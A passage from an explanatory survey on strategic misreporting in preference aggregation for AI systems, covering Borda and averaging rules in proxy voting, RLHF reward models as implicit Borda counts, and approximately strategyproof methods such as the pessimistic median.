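| True rankings | 1.06 | 1.47 | 0.47 | B | A |
| Proxies with random errors (expected values) | 1.05 | 1.41 | 0.53 | B | B |
| The 53 per cent falsely rank A, C, B | 1.06 | 0.94 | 1.00 | A | A |

Borda is robust here only in the sense that it elects B with or without the errors, a result that a majority of these voters would have liked to change. Kahng and colleagues caution that their two theorems are not directly comparable, because the two kinds of rule measure an option's lead differently.

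In the third row, the majority answer as if they preferred C to B, so their proxies rank B last and A wins. This is burying, the tactic already shown for the Borda count. Under a pairwise-majority-consistent rule, honest answers would have got them A, and the other 47 per cent could not have prevented it because they already rank B above A. In this electorate, voters have a reason to lie only under Borda, and errors change the winner only under the other rules. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that in other electorates, voters have reasons to lie under those rules too.

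Borda's robustness to prediction errors also preserves the effect of misreporting. If the proxies copy the false rankings in the third row with the same error rate, A still leads, with 1.05 points against 1.00 for C and 0.95 for B. Kahng and colleagues' theorem applies to whatever rankings the models are trained to predict, including false ones supplied by participants.

Burying becomes a bigger problem with more options, and the food system ranks hundreds of organisations. Green-Armytage simulated elections with 99 voters and tested a simple plan, in which everyone who prefers some other candidate to the winner ranks that candidate first and the winner last. Under Borda, the plan worked in 98 per cent of elections with ten candidates and in practically all of those with 20. Under minimax, which elects any candidate who beats all others head to head, it worked in 59 and 71 per cent. Kahng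 and colleagues do not include minimax among their examples of pairwise-majority-consistent rules.

These figures overstate the danger for the food system because they count elections in which a well-informed and perfectly coordinated group could succeed, whereas a participant in the food system has to give one set of answers for all future donations. The employee who picks from the top twelve can also overrule a suspicious result. But a small group with a shared interest could coordinate easily, and one such group, the three employees, would control nearly half the votes.

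Neither Noothigattu and colleagues nor Kahng and colleagues discuss participants who answer strategically. The first paper lists limitations including uninformed or hasty visitors, too few questions per person and a contentious choice of features. The second treats every difference between a predicted ranking and a true one as random error. When Lee and colleagues explain their choice of Borda, they also mention that it is monotonic and that an option elected by two separate groups wins when the groups vote together, but not that it is vulnerable to manipulation.

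The omission matters less for the Moral Machine data than for the food system, whose participants knew that their models would vote. The Moral Machine website was built to study how people judge these dilemmas, so visitors had little reason to think their answers would ever control a car.

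## 2023: what happens when groups misreport to an averaging rule

Cleo gained influence by lengthening her vector. Scaling every vector to length 1 prevents this, but she can still change her vector's direction. Feffer and colleagues studied this kind of misreporting with two groups of different sizes and an averaging rule like the one Noothigattu and colleagues used. If only the smaller group misreports, it gains something. If both groups keep adjusting their reports until neither can do better, the larger group wins every dispute.

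### Two groups and one averaged direction

In this model, all members of the majority share one true preference vector and all members of the minority share another. The minority makes up a fraction α of the population, which is less than half. Each group reports a vector of length 1, true or false, and the car uses the direction of the weighted average:

$$\theta_C \;\propto\; (1-\alpha)\,\theta_A + \alpha\,\theta_D$$

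Here $\theta_A$ is the majority's report and $\theta_D$ the minority's, and a star will mark their true vectors.

Each group's payoff is the share of cases decided its way, which depends on the angle between its true vector and the car's. The reason is that when a person compares two options, only the difference between their features matters. The person prefers the first option if the difference points to the same side as their preference vector, meaning within 90° of it. Feffer and colleagues assume that the difference is equally likely to point in any direction. Two vectors at an angle φ then disagree only when it falls into one of two opposite wedges, each φ wide. Together the wedges cover 2φ out of 360°, so

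$$\text{share of cases on which they disagree} = \frac{\varphi}{180^\circ}$$

If the averaged vector lies between the two true vectors, the car decides against the majority only where the minority wants it to. The minority's share of the disputes is then

$$\frac{\text{angle between } \theta_C \text{ and } \theta_A^*}{\text{angle between } \theta_D^* \text{ and } \theta_A^*}$$

### A 30 per cent minority

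Suppose 70 per cent of participants care only about how many lives the car saves, and 30 per cent care only about whether the people it saves were crossing legally. Their true vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are 90° apart. If both groups report honestly, the average is (0.7, 0.3). This is 23.2° from the majority's vector, so the minority wins 23.2/90, or 25.8 per cent, of the disputes.

The minority gets less than 30 per cent because averaging divides the straight line between the tips of the two vectors in proportion to the groups' sizes, but it doesn't divide the angle between them in the same proportion. A point 30 per cent of the way along the line is only 25.8 per cent of the way round the arc.

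The minority can do slightly better by misreporting. Picture the majority's contribution as an arrow of length 0.7, with the minority's arrow of length 0.3 starting at its tip. Depending on what the minority reports, its arrow can end anywhere on a circle of radius 0.3 around that tip. The average turns furthest from the majority's report when it just touches this circle, and there the minority's arrow is perpendicular to it. The largest possible turn is therefore

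$$\sin^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right) = \sin^{-1}\!\left(\frac{0.3}{0.7}\right) \approx 25.4^\circ$$

To achieve this, the minority reports (−0.43, 0.90), a vector 115.4° from the majority's. It pretends to count saving more lives as a point against an option. The minority now wins 25.4/90, or 28.2 per cent, of the disputes.

The gain is much larger at some other angles. The table gives the minority's share of disputes when it is 30 per cent of the population. In the middle column, the majority stays honest.

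| Angle between the true vectors | Both groups honest | Only the minority misreports | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 29.1% | 56.4% | 0% |
| 90° | 25.8% | 28.2% | 0% |
| 150° | 12.5% | 16.9% | 0% |
| 170° | 4.3% | 14.9% | no pure equilibrium |

The best false report is at 115.4° in every row, because the minority wants to turn the average as far as it can. A minority whose true vector is at 45° therefore exaggerates its disagreement, one at 150° understates it, and one at 115.4° does best by reporting honestly. If the true vectors are less than 25.4° apart, the minority can bring the average to its own vector and win every dispute.

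Small angles occur in real data. In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) fitted one vector to the Moral Machine answers from each of 137 countries. The average angle between two countries' vectors was 20.7°, and the largest was 53.5°. Angles between individuals were larger, with an average of 57.1° and a maximum of 147.3° among 404 people who judged which patients should receive a kidney.

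### The majority's reply

Feffer and colleagues prove that whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that makes the average point exactly along the majority's true vector. The minority can shift the average sideways by at most 0.3. The majority's contribution to the average has length 0.7, so the majority can cancel that shift and still keep the average pointing in its true direction.

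The last column of the table follows from this. In a pure equilibrium, neither group randomises its report. If the average differed from the majority's true vector, the majority could gain by changing its report to make them match. So in any pure equilibrium, the car decides every case as the majority wants.

The equilibrium reports have a simple form. The minority reports the vector perpendicular to the majority's true vector, on its own side. The majority leans away from the minority by the largest turn the minority can cause:

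$$\theta_A' = \frac{\sqrt{1-2\alpha}\;\theta_A^* - \alpha\,\theta_D'}{1-\alpha}$$

where $\theta_A'$ and $\theta_D'$ are the equilibrium reports. For the 30 per cent minority at 90°, they cancel as follows.

| | Weight on lives | Weight on legal crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Majority reports | 0.904 | −0.429 |
| Multiplied by 0.7 | 0.632 | −0.300 |
| Minority reports | 0 | 1 |
| Multiplied by 0.3 | 0 | 0.300 |
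| Sum | 0.632 | 0 |

The sum points along (1, 0), the majority's true vector. The majority gets this result by pretending to prefer people who cross illegally. The minority's report happens to be true, since its true vector is already perpendicular to the majority's, and no lie would help it.

The minority still gets its way in half of all cases, because the groups agree on half. With honest reports it would get its way in about 63 per cent. A larger minority loses more from misreporting. With 49 per cent of the population and the same vectors, it would win 48.7 per cent of disputes if everyone were honest and none in equilibrium.

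### Why nearly opposite groups never settle

The majority defends itself by reporting a vector turned away from the minority's. This can backfire if the groups are nearly opposite. If the majority's true vector is at 0° and the minority's is at 170°, turning the majority's report more than 10° away brings it closer to the minority's vector from the other side.

1. The minority reports 90° and the majority leans to −25.4°. The average is at 0°, as the majority wants.
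2. From −25.4°, the minority's true vector is 195.4° away in one direction but only 164.6° in the other. The minority therefore switches sides and reports −140.8°. This pulls the average to −50.8°, which is 139° from its true vector instead of 170°.
3. The majority leans to 15.7° and brings the average back to 0°.
4. The shorter way to 170° now runs through positive angles again, so the minority switches back.

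The adjustments never end. After the second step, the car also decides against both groups whenever they agree, which is in about one case in 18.

Feffer and colleagues show that a pure equilibrium exists if the angle between the true vectors is less than

$$180^\circ - \sin^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)$$

For a 30 per cent minority, this limit is 154.6°. Beyond it, the majority leans so far that its report passes the point directly opposite the minority's true vector, and the minority gains by switching sides. At exactly 154.6°, the minority can pull equally well in either direction, so it can't gain by switching, and an equilibrium still exists under the usual definition. Feffer and colleagues, however, rule one out at this angle as well as beyond it.

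The limit falls as the groups become more equal in size, and is 125° for a 45 per cent minority. The paper does not analyse randomised reports, so we can't infer from the lack of a pure equilibrium how the minority would fare.

### Does it require collusion?

So far each group has acted as a single player. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that nobody needs to collude, as long as people know the direction of the average and the sizes of the groups. They reason that if a group did worse without colluding, some member would be failing to maximise their own payoff. That doesn't follow in general, since people who act separately often do worse than they could together.

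The paper's conclusion does hold for the equilibrium in the worked case, if 70 people are in the majority, 30 are in the minority, and all give their group's equilibrium report. Nobody in the majority has a reason to change their report, because the car already decides every case their way. Each minority member's report is already at a right angle to the average, so no other report from that person would turn the average further.

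Reaching the equilibrium is harder when members act separately. Suppose everyone starts out honest, with the average at 23.2°. Each member of the majority then picks the report that would help most if nobody else changed, about −67°. If all 70 do this at once, the average moves to about −52°, further from what they want than before. To misreport by the right amount, each member needs to know how far the others are misreporting.

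The endless switching, however, does require collusion. With the true vectors 170° apart, one member of the minority can turn the average by less than 2°, too little to make switching sides worthwhile. So if the 100 people act separately, an equilibrium exists at this angle too, and the majority wins every dispute.

### What the other assumptions do

Feffer and colleagues say the problems persist when group members differ, as they do in real groups, but don't prove anything about that case. In a small example, three people want the car's vector to point at 0°, 20° and 60°. In equilibrium they report −70°, 20° and 110°. The two outer reports cancel, and the person in the middle gets exactly what they want. This suggests that strategic averaging can act like a median when people differ. A united majority gets its full preference because the middle person is always one of its members, but if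 the majority is divided, the middle can lie closer to the minority.

The restriction to two dimensions matters less. Two vectors always lie in a common plane, and Feffer and colleagues prove that with more features, any pure equilibrium must lie in the plane of the two true vectors. If the majority's report left that plane, the minority could pull the average straight towards its own vector instead of back to the majority's. The true vectors of three groups may not share a plane.

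The percentages depend on cases being spread evenly in all directions. The majority wins however they are spread, because a car that uses the majority's own vector decides every case the way the majority wants.

Feffer and colleagues also assume that people report vectors directly, while the actual system learns them from answers. To shift a vector by 25.4°, a person has to change about 14 per cent of their answers, or roughly two of the 13 dilemmas in a Moral Machine session. But 13 answers are too few to determine the whole vector, so the person couldn't control the shift very precisely. This would be easier with longer questionnaires and fewer features, such as the eight used in the kidney study.

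The majority has its advantage because the vectors' length is fixed at 1. If vectors could have any length, as in the original Moral Machine system, either group could bring the average to its own direction whatever the other reported, so there would be no pure equilibrium at any angle.

### Averages with end points

Averaging can give a minority part of what it wants. In *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, Renault and Trannoy (2003) studied voters who act alone and each report a single number within fixed limits, which the rule then averages. Their examples include the French training tax, which firms must pay but can direct to an institution they choose, so the overall split is a weighted average of their choices. They prove that the equilibrium result is unique and that most voters report one of the two limits.

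Suppose the car averages reports of *r*, the penalty per decade of age, and accepts only values from 0 to 1. Seven people want 0.2 and three want 0.8. In equilibrium, the seven report 0, the three report 1, and the average is 0.3. The majority wants a lower average but can't report less than 0. If the seven wanted 0.4, they could get exactly 0.4 by each reporting about 0.14 while the three still reported 1. In this example, the minority can pull the average above the value the majority wants only when the minority's share of the vote is larger than that value.

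Directions in a plane have no such end points, so the majority can always exaggerate further. A designer could create end points by accepting only weights of zero or more. In the worked case, this would rule out each group's best lie, because both lies need a negative weight. Honest reporting would be an equilibrium, and the minority would keep its 25.8 per cent. However, people whose true weight is negative could not report it.

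### Can a rule be strategyproof and still give the minority a say?

Feffer and colleagues consider two strategyproof alternatives. The first is the coordinate-wise median of the reports, which in the worked case is (1, 0) because 70 per cent of people report those values. Nobody has a reason to lie, but the minority loses every dispute even when everyone is honest, so they think this rule might be worse than averaging. The second, letting the proxies vote on each pair of options, has the same result.

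Under random dictatorship, the other alternative, the minority wins 30 per cent of disputes on average. But if the car draws one person and uses that person's vector permanently, the minority has a 70 per cent chance of losing every dispute. If the car draws again for each case, it might decide two identical cases differently. Feffer and colleagues also cite the objection that people may trust a randomly drawn colleague more than a random member of the public.

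Baharav and colleagues propose the angular mean, the direction with the smallest weighted sum of squared angles to the reported vectors. With two groups, it divides the angle between them in proportion to their sizes. In the worked case, it lies at 27° and the minority wins exactly 30 per cent of disputes. But they assume honest reports, and a minority can gain more by lying under the angular mean than under averaging. If the minority reports 179° instead of 90°, the result moves to 53.7° and the minority wins almost 60 per cent of disputes. If the minority is honest and the majority reports −38.6°, the result moves to 0° and the majority wins every dispute.

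Renault and Trannoy show that when voters have equal weight and may report anything from 0 to 1, the equilibrium average is the median of a list that combines everyone's true preferred values with a set of evenly spaced fixed ballots. With ten voters, the fixed ballots are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. Taking this median is one of the strategyproof rules that Moulin identified in 1980. A designer could therefore compute it directly from honest reports instead of averaging and letting people exaggerate.

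Feffer and colleagues mention in a footnote that it may be possible to turn directions in a plane into points on a line, where Moulin's result applies. Suppose the designer accepts only directions from 0° to 90° and has ten participants, seven at 0° and three at 90°. If the designer adds fixed ballots at 9°, 18° and so on up to 81°, the median of all the ballots is 27°, the same as the angular mean of the participants' directions.

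The table compares the minority's share of disputes in the worked case. In the last two columns, one group reports whatever is best for it while the other reports honestly.

| Rule | Both groups honest | Only the minority misreports | Only the majority misreports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of vectors of length 1 | 25.8% | 28.2% | 0% |
| Angular mean | 30% | almost 60% | 0% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0% | 0% | 0% |
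| Random dictatorship, new draw for each case | 30% on average | no gain from lying | no gain from lying |
| Median with fixed ballots, 0° to 90° | 30% | no gain from lying | no gain from lying |

The median with fixed ballots does so well partly because the two groups are at opposite ends of the permitted range. If the designer accepted directions from −90° to 90° and spaced the fixed ballots evenly across that range, the median would be 0° and the minority would again win nothing. The method also needs all the directions to lie on a single arc, which they generally don't when there are three or more features.

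## 2023 to 2025: strategic raters of AI systems and an approximately strategyproof method

In Feffer and colleagues' model, each group reports its own vector and the car averages them. Chatbot developers usually pool comparisons from many raters and fit a single model to all of them, so no rater has a proxy of their own. Each rater still influences the result and may have a reason to answer falsely.

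### How comparisons train a reward model

Developers call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer then fits a reward model, which gives every possible response a score, and trains the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe the standard version, in which a rater picks response *a* over response *b* with probability

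$$\frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)}+e^{u(b)}}$$

where *u* is the score. The developer fits the scores by maximum likelihood. Because the model doesn't record who gave which answer, it treats a disagreement between two raters as if one person had wavered.

### Pooled raters as an unintended Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Its developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Most users come from richer families and prefer other advice, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. Suppose mentioning the grant lowers utility by 0.1 for 80 per cent of users and raises it by 1 for the other 20 per cent. Mentioning it would raise average utility by 0.12, but the developer's data record only which response each user prefers, not by how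 much.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained this way ranks responses by their Borda count, which here means the average share of comparisons a response wins against the others. They assume unlimited answers, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, and scores that can take any value. Let *p*(*a*, *b*) be the share of raters who prefer *a* to *b*, and σ(*t*) the chance of picking an option whose score leads by *t*. Apart from a penalty that keeps the scores finite, the best-fitting scores satisfy, for every response *a*,

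$$\sum_b p(a,b) = \sum_b \sigma\big(u(a)-u(b)\big)$$

The left side is *a*'s Borda count, up to a constant factor. The right side is larger for responses with higher scores, so the scores and Borda counts must rank responses in the same order. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that developers adopt this voting rule even when they mean to stay neutral about how to combine people's preferences.

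Borda rewards burying, and Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that raters may have an incentive to misreport. They cite voting theory and don't work out a case, but adding a few responses to their example gives one. Suppose there are also four useless responses, which everyone ranks below both the grant information and the other advice.

| Average share of comparisons won | Other advice | Grant information | Each useless response |
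|---|---|---|---|
| All raters answer honestly | 96% | 84% | 30% |
| The 20 per cent bury the other advice | 80% | 84% | 34% |

In the second row, the low-income raters claim to prefer even the useless responses to the other advice. Grant information now has the highest score, although 80 per cent of raters would prefer a different response. The tactic would have failed for a group this small if there had been only one useless response, so a developer who compares only plausible responses makes it harder to use.

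Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the effect of pooling on real data. They trained reward models on pairs of answers, half of which raters had judged for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on the helpfulness judgments scored the harmful answer higher 52.4 per cent of the time, compared with 3.7 per cent for the model trained only on the harmlessness judgments and 25.1 per cent for the model trained on both.

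Their remedy is to estimate a range of scores for each response and judge the response by the bottom of that range. In one version, this cut the rate from 32.1 to 13.4 per cent. However, the method deals with honest disagreement and might make burying easier, because a minority that falsely ranks a response last widens that response's range and lowers the bottom.

Whether a rater gains by burying also depends on how the finished system uses the scores. A chatbot that always gives the highest-scoring response behaves like a Borda election. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, instead analyse a system that chooses randomly between two options, with the probabilities the scores imply. If it gets the same mix of questions as the raters did, everyone's expected payoff is the same as if the system picked a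 rater at random for each question and copied that rater's answer.

The lie in the table backfires under such a system. Grant information stays at 84 per cent, while useless responses replace some of the other advice. Burying backfired in the same way in the lottery with one ticket per Borda point. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that pooled training of this kind is strategyproof if honest raters always pick the option they prefer. If honest answers contain some randomness, raters can gain by misreporting, for instance by answering more consistently, as Cleo did.

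### One rater against 99

Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the developer knows which rater gave which answers. Each of *k* raters answers *n* comparisons that the developer fixed in advance. The developer estimates a preference vector for each rater and then chooses a policy, or a rule for how the system responds to every prompt. A rater's payoff is the average score of the system's responses according to that rater's true vector. The developer wants to maximize the raters' total payoff.

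Maximising the total reported score gives raters a reason to lie. For example, suppose two responses have features (½, ½) and (¾, 0), and two raters have vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). If both raters are honest, the first response wins with a total of 1 against ¾, and the first rater gets ½. If the first rater instead reports (1, −1), pretending to dislike the second feature, the first response's total falls to ½, so the second response wins and the first rater gets ¾.

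Some developers propose maximising the payoff of the least satisfied rater instead. The same lie can work there. If the second rater's vector is (½, ½) and both raters report honestly, the system chooses the first response, which gives each rater ½. If the first rater reports (1, −1), that response appears to give them nothing, so the system switches to the second response.

Kleine Buening and colleagues then show how much harm a single rater can do by misreporting. The table makes their example concrete by assuming 100 raters and naming the features.

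| | Accuracy | Humour | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.9999 | 0 | 0 |
| Response B | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99995 |
| True weights of each of 99 raters | 1/99 | 0 | 0 |
| True weights of the last rater | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| What the last rater reports | 0 | 0 | 1 |

None of the raters cares about length. With honest reports, A has a total score of 0.9999 and B has 0.01, so the system chooses A and the last rater gets nothing. If the last rater claims to care about length, B's reported total rises to 0.99995, just enough to win. The last rater then gains 0.01, while the other 99 together lose almost 1. Reporting a preference for humour would not be enough, because B contains so little of it that even the longest permitted vector would add only 0.01.

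The example depends on the vectors having different lengths, with the last rater's 99 times as long as anyone else's. If the developer scaled every vector to length 1, A would lead by about 99 to 1 and the lie would achieve nothing.

### Why strategyproof methods can lose almost everything

A developer could insist on a strategyproof method, but Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that in the worst case such a method achieves only 1/*k* of the best total payoff, even with unlimited answers.

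Their proof gives every response its own feature, so that raters can hold any ranking. Each rater values their favourite response at 1, their second choice at just under 1 and the rest at almost nothing. If a strategyproof method involves no randomness and at least three responses can win, one rater must be a dictator by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Suppose the dictator ranks A first and B second, while the other 99 raters rank B first and A last. The method chooses A, with a total value of about 1, although B would give almost 100. If only two responses can win, the method fails when everyone considers both nearly worthless.

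The argument for methods that use chance is less secure. In its example, each rater has a different favourite, but all share a second choice. Following a randomly drawn rater yields a total utility of about 1, while the shared second choice yields almost 100. To rule out better lotteries, the proof relies on Gibbard's theorem about voting with chance. That theorem covers schemes in which lying never helps a voter, whatever utilities are consistent with their ranking, but the proof applies this condition to only one set of utilities for each ranking.

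At least one lottery is an exception to the argument. The system picks a rater at random and lets them choose the probability of each response, provided that the squares of the probabilities add up to no more than ½. The rater's report doesn't affect which probabilities are allowed, so they have no reason to lie. They can't put all the probability on their favourite, and they do best by splitting it almost equally between their top two, which makes the total about 50.

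This lottery does badly with other preferences, so the 1/*k* limit may still hold for methods that use chance, but the proof doesn't establish it. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that nobody has an explicit description of all strategyproof lotteries for people who care about expected payoffs.

The limit also does not apply where every decision is between two options. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that if raters' linear preferences are known, holding a separate vote on each pair is strategyproof, as majority voting was for Ana's car. They also show that one such rule, random dictatorship, can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the best total payoff when a few people feel strongly about something and most people mildly prefer the opposite. The loss was limited in their data on kidneys, food donations, crash dilemmas and chatbot responses.

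### The pessimistic median, step by step

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose the Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), a method that leaves a small incentive to lie in exchange for better decisions.

1. Estimate each rater's preference vector separately.
2. Draw a confidence set around each estimate, a region that very probably contains the vector the rater answered from. The region shrinks as the rater answers more questions, and it is narrowest for features that the questions tested most.
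3. Pick one vector from each rater's region and take the coordinate-wise median. Doing this in every possible way produces a set of possible medians.
4. Score each policy by the median in that set that makes it look worst, and choose the policy with the best worst-case score.

In symbols, let $z_\pi$ be the average features of the responses under policy π, and $\mathscr{C}$ the set of possible medians. The method chooses

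$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\theta\in\mathscr{C}}\; \theta\cdot z_\pi$$

For example, suppose there are three raters and one feature, humour, which the system can set anywhere from −1 (entirely serious) to 1 (as funny as possible). To keep the arithmetic simple, every estimate equals the rater's true weight.

| | Weight on humour | Range with few answers | Range with nine times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
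| Rater 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Rater 2 | −0.4 | −0.7 to −0.1 | −0.5 to −0.3 |
| Rater 3 | 0.2 | −0.1 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Possible medians | | −0.1 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.3 |

With many answers, every possible median is positive, so the system sets humour to 1. With few answers, the median could be negative or positive, so either humour or seriousness could do harm, and the system sets humour to 0.

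Rater 3 can now gain by exaggerating. If they answer as if their weight were 0.6, their range becomes 0.3 to 0.9 and the lowest possible median rises to 0.2. The system then sets humour to 1, and rater 3 gains 0.2. Raters 1 and 2 can't gain by exaggerating, because their ranges lie entirely on the side of zero they want. A rater has reason to exaggerate only if their range reaches zero, and then their true weight is probably small, so they have little to gain.

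The proof of approximate strategyproofness shows that a rater can gain by lying only because the developer has to estimate that rater's own vector when turning their answers into a model. If the developer knew that vector exactly, the method would be fully strategyproof, even if everyone else's vectors had to be estimated.

Rater 3's lie is close to a correcting misreport, since it makes the system act on a preference that rater 3 really has. It also raises the average payoff from 0 to 0.1. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that this holds more generally, because any lie that is safe whatever the other raters do keeps the true sign of every weight and at most exaggerates its size. They show that such exaggeration preserves their guarantee on total welfare.

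### Why the system must be able to adjust each feature separately

All this depends on Kleine Buening and colleagues' assumption that the average features of the available policies fill a hyperrectangle, which is a box with any number of dimensions. For example, if humour and length can each average anything from −1 to 1, there must be a policy that achieves each combination of the two.

When the feasible policies form a box, so that each feature can vary independently between a minimum and a maximum, the best policy for a known weight vector sets each feature to its maximum if its weight is positive and to its minimum if its weight is negative. With an odd number of raters, the median weight on a feature is positive exactly when most raters' weights on it are positive. So if the developer knows all the raters' vectors, the method amounts to a separate majority vote on each feature, and no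 rater can gain by lying.

The coordinate-wise median loses this protection without the box. In an earlier example, a participant with the vector (2, 0) reported (4, 0) and moved the median from (2, 1) to (3, 1). In a box, this lie doesn't change the outcome, because both medians have the same signs. But suppose the system must choose between one extra unit of the first feature and 2.5 extra units of the second. With honest reports, the second option wins by 2.5 to 2. The lie raises the first option's score to 3, so the system chooses that option, which the participant prefers.

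For real choices, the achievable region is rarely a box. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that when a system chooses between pairs of options, the region's edges run parallel to the differences between the paired options. The region is therefore a box lined up with the features only if each pair differs in a single feature. Ana's car doesn't meet this condition, because its cases set lives against age and so the paired options differ in both.

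### How much a rater can gain, and how much welfare the method can lose

Let *d* be the number of features and δ the probability that the guarantee fails. With probability at least 1 − δ, rater *i* can gain at most

$$C\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad \kappa_i=\max_{\pi}\sqrt{z_\pi^{\top}\Sigma_i^{-1}z_\pi}$$

where *C* is an unspecified constant and $\Sigma_i$ records how much rater *i*'s questions varied each feature.

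The factor $\kappa_i$ measures how well a rater's questions cover all the policies the system might adopt. Suppose two features can each average anything from −1 to 1, and each question changes one feature by one unit. If half the questions test each feature, κ is 2. If 90 per cent test the first, κ is 3.3, and if none test the second, κ has no finite value. The rater can't change κ by lying, because it depends on the questions, not the answers.

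Guarantees for methods that assume honest raters usually need good coverage of only the best policy. Here the other raters may report anything, and their reports could lead the system to any policy, so even a question about a seemingly irrelevant feature may affect incentives. If the developer only needs honesty to be an equilibrium, each rater can assume the others are honest, and covering the policy that honest answers would produce is enough.

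With 10 features, 100 raters and δ = 0.05, the square-root term is about 1.1 if each rater answers 14 questions, the average on the Moral Machine website. Reducing it tenfold, to 0.11, takes a hundred times as many answers, or 1,400 per rater. These numbers are not the gains a rater could expect, because the constant *C* is unknown. The proof shows that *C* contains a factor of at least 4, which rises to about 22 if responses can score as high as 3. The factor rises because larger scores make raters more consistent, and near-certain answers reveal little about the exact size of a weight.

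The second guarantee limits the welfare that the method loses, meaning the gap between the best possible average payoff and the one it achieves:

$$C\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}} \;+\; C\,k\,\kappa^{*}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $\kappa^*$ measures coverage of the best policy only, for the rater whose questions cover it worst. The first term comes from using a median instead of an average, and the second from errors in the estimates.

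Adding raters shrinks the first term but enlarges the second, unless each rater also answers more questions. In the same example, the first square root is about 0.87. The second, multiplied by *k*, is about 11 when each rater gives 1,400 answers. Reducing it to 0.11 would take 14 million answers per rater. The factor *k* is probably larger than necessary. The proof changes one rater's vector at a time and adds up the effects, but the median of a list can't move by more than the largest change in any of its numbers.

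The first term has a more serious problem, because it relies on a lemma that the median of the raters' weights approaches their average as the number of raters grows. The lemma holds if the weights are spread symmetrically around the average, but not in general. In the Pell Grant example, the average weight on grant information is 0.12, but the median stays at −0.1 however many raters there are. The method would leave the grant out, just as the pooled reward model did. Kleine Buening and colleagues' claim that their method converges to the best policy therefore needs a further condition on how preferences are distributed.

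The guarantees also assume that the features capture everything raters care about, which isn't true of people like Ben. The paper has no experiments, so it doesn't show how large either loss would be in practice.

### Paying raters to be honest

A mechanism that uses payments can remove the incentive to lie and still choose the policy with the highest total payoff. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) mentions Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanisms, which charge each person for the loss their report causes everyone else.

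In the case with two raters and two responses, the first rater gained ¼ by reporting (1, −1). That lie reduces the second rater's payoff by ½, because the system switches to a response worth nothing to them. Under VCG, the first rater would have to pay that ½ and would end up ¼ worse off than if they had reported honestly. When both raters report honestly, the first pays nothing and the second pays ¼, because without the second rater the system would have chosen the response worth ¾ to the first rater instead of the one worth ½.

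VCG needs payoffs measured in money, but comparisons show at most how consistently a rater prefers one response, not what they would pay for it. Willingness to pay also depends on wealth, so a low-income student might be outbid by a richer one who cares less. Charging people may defeat the purpose of consulting them, as it would if a food charity billed a pantry for influencing who receives donations. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments because they think payments are often impractical.

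Other schemes pay raters according to how their answers relate to other people's. The simplest, output agreement, pays two raters when they give the same answer. This can work when both are trying to judge the same fact, but it can penalise honest differences in preference. If 80 per cent of raters dislike grant information, a rater who wants it has a one in five chance of matching a randomly chosen partner by saying so, and a four in five chance by lying. The survey also mentions the Bayesian truth serum, which asks people to predict others' answers as well as give their own, and rewards answers that are more common than predicted.

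These payments mainly address raters who would otherwise be careless, or who have no stake in the result. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan model raters who choose how much effort to make and whether to be truthful. A rater who cares what the chatbot does has a further reason to lie, and the payment has to outweigh whatever they would gain by steering the chatbot.

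A developer can also reward raters with influence. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) studies a platform that collects feedback in rounds and weights each worker's answers. It defines a scheme as truthful if honest workers end up with more long-term influence or payment than they could get by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe an earlier scheme by Hao and Duan that identifies the most accurate rater over time and adjusts the weights accordingly. That scheme assumes raters want to influence the estimated scores, not the system's behaviour. It also needs a correct answer to measure raters against, and there may not be one when raters want different things.

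## 2025 to 2026: how learning from few questions opens and closes room for misreporting

Under the pessimistic median, raters could gain by lying only because the developer had to estimate their preferences from their answers. Estimation causes the same problem in proxy voting. Even if a voting rule gives people no reason to lie on a ballot, they may still have a reason to lie to the model that votes for them.

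### Why honesty pays when the proxy is exact

Suppose every proxy copies its owner's preferences exactly, and the proxies decide each case by a separate majority vote between two options, A and B. Suppose also that participants value the cases separately, so how much they care about one decision doesn't depend on how the others turn out. Apart from a constant that no vote can change, a participant's expected payoff is then

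$$\sum_z q_z\,v_z\,P_z$$

where $q_z$ is how often case *z* comes up, $v_z$ is how much more the participant values A than B in that case (a negative number if they prefer B), and $P_z$ is the chance that A wins.

A participant's report affects this sum only through their proxy's vote in each case, and an extra vote for A can never lower $P_z$. Given an honest report, an exact proxy votes for A wherever $v_z$ is positive and for B wherever it is negative, so no false report can improve any term of the sum.

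Wojtowicz and colleagues prove their theorem about case-by-case voting this way. Besides simple majorities, the theorem covers rules that give some votes more weight, involve chance, or differ from case to case, as long as an extra vote for an option never hurts it and a unanimous vote always wins.

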